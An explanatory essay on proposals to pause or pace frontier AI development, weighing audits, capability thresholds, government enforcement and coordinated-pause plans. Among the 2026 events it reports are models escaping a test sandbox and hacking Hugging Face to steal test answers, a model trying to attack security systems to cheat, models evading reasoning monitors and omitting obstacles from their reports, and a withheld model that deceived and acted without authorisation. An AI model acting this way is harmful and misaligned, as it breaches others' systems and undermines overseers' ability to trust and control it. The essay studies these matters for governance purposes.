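Barnett was quite uncertain about a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good, partly because keeping it in force for decades might require a global police state. He feared that a brief pause could become indefinite, and cited Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. If developers had to prove that a model was safe before resuming, he doubted that they could do it in six months,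 or perhaps even in decades.

Piper feared that companies would go straight back to building powerful models after six months, while Barnett feared that governments might never let them resume. Both outcomes have precedents. Barnett counts the 1970s halt to recombinant DNA experiments among the moratoriums that ended quickly. Scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 and worked out rules under which the research could continue. The Future of Life Institute, which also cited that halt, hoped AI developers would do the same.

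## Would audits work better than a pause, and what would make developers stop?

Piper and the Future of Life Institute both wanted outside audits and disagreed mostly about the order. The institute's letter proposed stopping training first, while Piper, in her Planned Obsolescence essay, preferred to test first. She didn't say what should happen if a model failed, but an audit that can't stop anything would achieve little, so her plan needs a halt when a model fails.

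The order matters most while good tests are still missing. The letter's approach would stop training until the tests exist, which gives developers a strong reason to help finish them. Piper's would let training continue in the meantime. In March 2023 the two approaches would probably have led to opposite decisions. OpenAI had let ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, check GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release. The team concluded that the version it tested didn't have them, according to *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Given that result, Piper's rule would have let OpenAI start on a larger model, while the letter would have stopped it. Supporters of the letter could fairly reply that the tests were too new for a pass to mean much.

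*Coordinated Pausing* also takes up the question Piper left open. It proposes that all frontier developers pause certain research and development if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one developer's model. A developer that reported such a result would not lose ground to its rivals, but the rivals would have a strong motive to dispute it.

Auditing before training raises a further problem, because the model doesn't exist yet. Testers have to examine the previous model, or an early version of the new one, and estimate how much more capable the next round of training will make it. If a model becomes dangerous at capability level D, and one round of training can add up to G, testers must call a halt at D − G or lower. Larger steps therefore require developers to stop earlier, which is a good argument for the small steps Piper wanted. In practice, testers can only guess at G, because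 capabilities don't lie on a single scale.

Her plan therefore needs a test that detects the danger, a threshold that developers can't move when they reach it, and someone who can enforce a stop.

### Do the tests detect the danger?

Testers can now show with little doubt that a model has some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate test by experts, it broke through a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. But the perfect score also shows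 how quickly a test can stop being useful, since ExploitBench can't distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

The testing itself can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Piper thought of audits as a safeguard that comes before the dangerous step, but developers need secure containment before they can safely audit models this capable.

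Measuring a model's capabilities also doesn't show how it will behave. After the breach, OpenAI gave models some of its hardest hacking tasks, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

This is encouraging only if Astra behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that tests will become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores from one model to the next mean that developers are falling behind. He may be too pessimistic about the trend, but a model can hide a bad intention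 or a skill and can't fake breaking into a browser, so a clean result on an alignment test is clearly weaker evidence than a successful attack in a capability test.

Outsiders already do some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. But they tested the model after OpenAI had trained it, which is later than Piper wanted.

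### Thresholds and promises to stop

Several developers have written down what would make them stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Nolan writes that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it can build better controls.

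OpenAI slowed model development in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level, and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

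Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. So these policies can have some effect, though the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI set the threshold, rated the model, decided that the safeguards were sufficient and restarted the large run while rewriting the framework. Its judgement may have been right, but Piper wanted third parties to do the auditing so that nobody would have to take a developer's word for it.

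Timing is also a problem. OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, so it went from High to Critical in about seven months at most. A three-month outside audit would have taken up nearly half of that time.

Other promises have become weaker. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures failed to keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that rivals would carry on regardless. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both changes make a developer's restraint depend on what its competitors do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the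 two companies were publicly at odds in August 2026. Days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down, OpenAI paused some of its work.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

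The fault seems to have been closely tied to the model's main attraction, its ability to work without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at this than GPT-6 Astra. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

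OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is good evidence that alignment tests can keep a developer from releasing a product it wants to sell, which few people could have shown in 2023. It is weaker evidence that a developer would stop when stopping would hurt it badly. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety. The hold also applied to the release of a finished model, whereas Piper wanted the check to come before training. A model that deceives its developers can do damage inside the company even if it is never released.

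Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz notes that it was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Judging by the alignment tests, OpenAI had roughly returned to a standard it had already accepted. The tests don't show whether its researchers understood what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 or simply produced a version that scored better.

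### Who could enforce a stop?

The US government has shown that it can delay a model's release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. The government therefore had the enforcement power that Piper's plan needs, but developers had no published threshold for when it would use that power.

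The EU's rules are clearer. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to test the model and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

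These powers come closer to Piper's proposal than anything that existed in 2023, but they are much better suited to stopping a sale than a training run. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems during tests, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If those lawyers are right, Europe can do little about a dangerous model until its developer starts selling it.

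### "Pacing the Frontier"

A developer that stops alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow frontier model development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

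Employees of the leading labs published a more cautious request, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

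The 2023 letter asked for a pause even though nobody could verify one. The employees asked first for a way to verify a pause, which is closer to Piper's view that early steps matter mainly as preparation for stopping at the brink.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories the day after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. In an early count, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, which had no signatories listed as working at OpenAI.

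Some critics thought the employees had asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, compared their opening sentence to engineers praising the commute over a bridge that might collapse. If experts disagreed that badly about a real bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because readers would think of security breaches while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

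The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects objections to the statement. Critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from smaller competitors, thought them naive about China, and asked why they wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The last point has some force, since within weeks OpenAI had paused part of its training without any government's help. But a company that can pause for two weeks may not be able to pause for a year, and the employees wanted tools for longer stops. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement and went further, calling for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*).

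### Promising to stop if everyone else does

Protesters have asked each lab for something simpler, a public commitment to pause if all the others do. A lab that makes this promise gives up nothing unless all the others make it too. A lab that blames its rivals for the race would struggle to justify refusing.

Whether the promise would hold depends on what the labs want. Public promises could be enough if each lab prefers a general halt to a race and races only because it expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would gain by secretly continuing while the others stopped, so promises would not be enough and somebody would have to inspect them all. Requiring all the labs to take part also gives each one a veto, including xAI and the Chinese labs. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle, since it restricts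 agreements between competitors.

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Shortly before, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

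OpenAI then proposed something very close to Piper's audits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), labs would agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human abilities. A developer that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would capture improvements in algorithms that a limit on training compute misses, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can do harm, so OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

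The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. This is a sensible place to start, but it is awkward for OpenAI because its newest model is better at evading monitors than the previous one in some tests. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass, and labs are most likely to disagree about those details.

### A slowdown that governments verify

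The most ambitious plan for stopping together is "AI 2040: Plan A", a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can keep up. AI research becomes transparent, and many companies and countries are allowed to nearly catch up with the frontier. Inspectors have to make sure that no state can turn a large computing cluster into a sudden superintelligence project, a condition that Buteau treats as central in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Companies in several countries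 then scale up slowly. Rodriguez and Cox describe the result as a cautious decade in which researchers work on alignment, governments spread the technology's power widely, and people keep the process reversible.

The plan has much in common with Piper's ideal of small steps and repeated testing. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan adds a way to hold rivals to the same pace, which Piper's sketch lacked. It also requires far more political agreement than a programme of audits, which one country could begin alone.

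Piper and Barnett both worried that a pause could shrink the leader's lead, whereas Plan A deliberately lets the others catch up, partly so that no small group of executives or officials ends up in sole control of superintelligence. That makes sense while the deal holds, because a developer can slow down without a lead if its rivals can't speed up. But if the deal broke down, more developers would start a new race from nearly the same position.

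Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that his group were not "de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. He became much more hopeful about the world's choices after "Pacing the Frontier" came out, though he stressed that his probabilities were only guesses.
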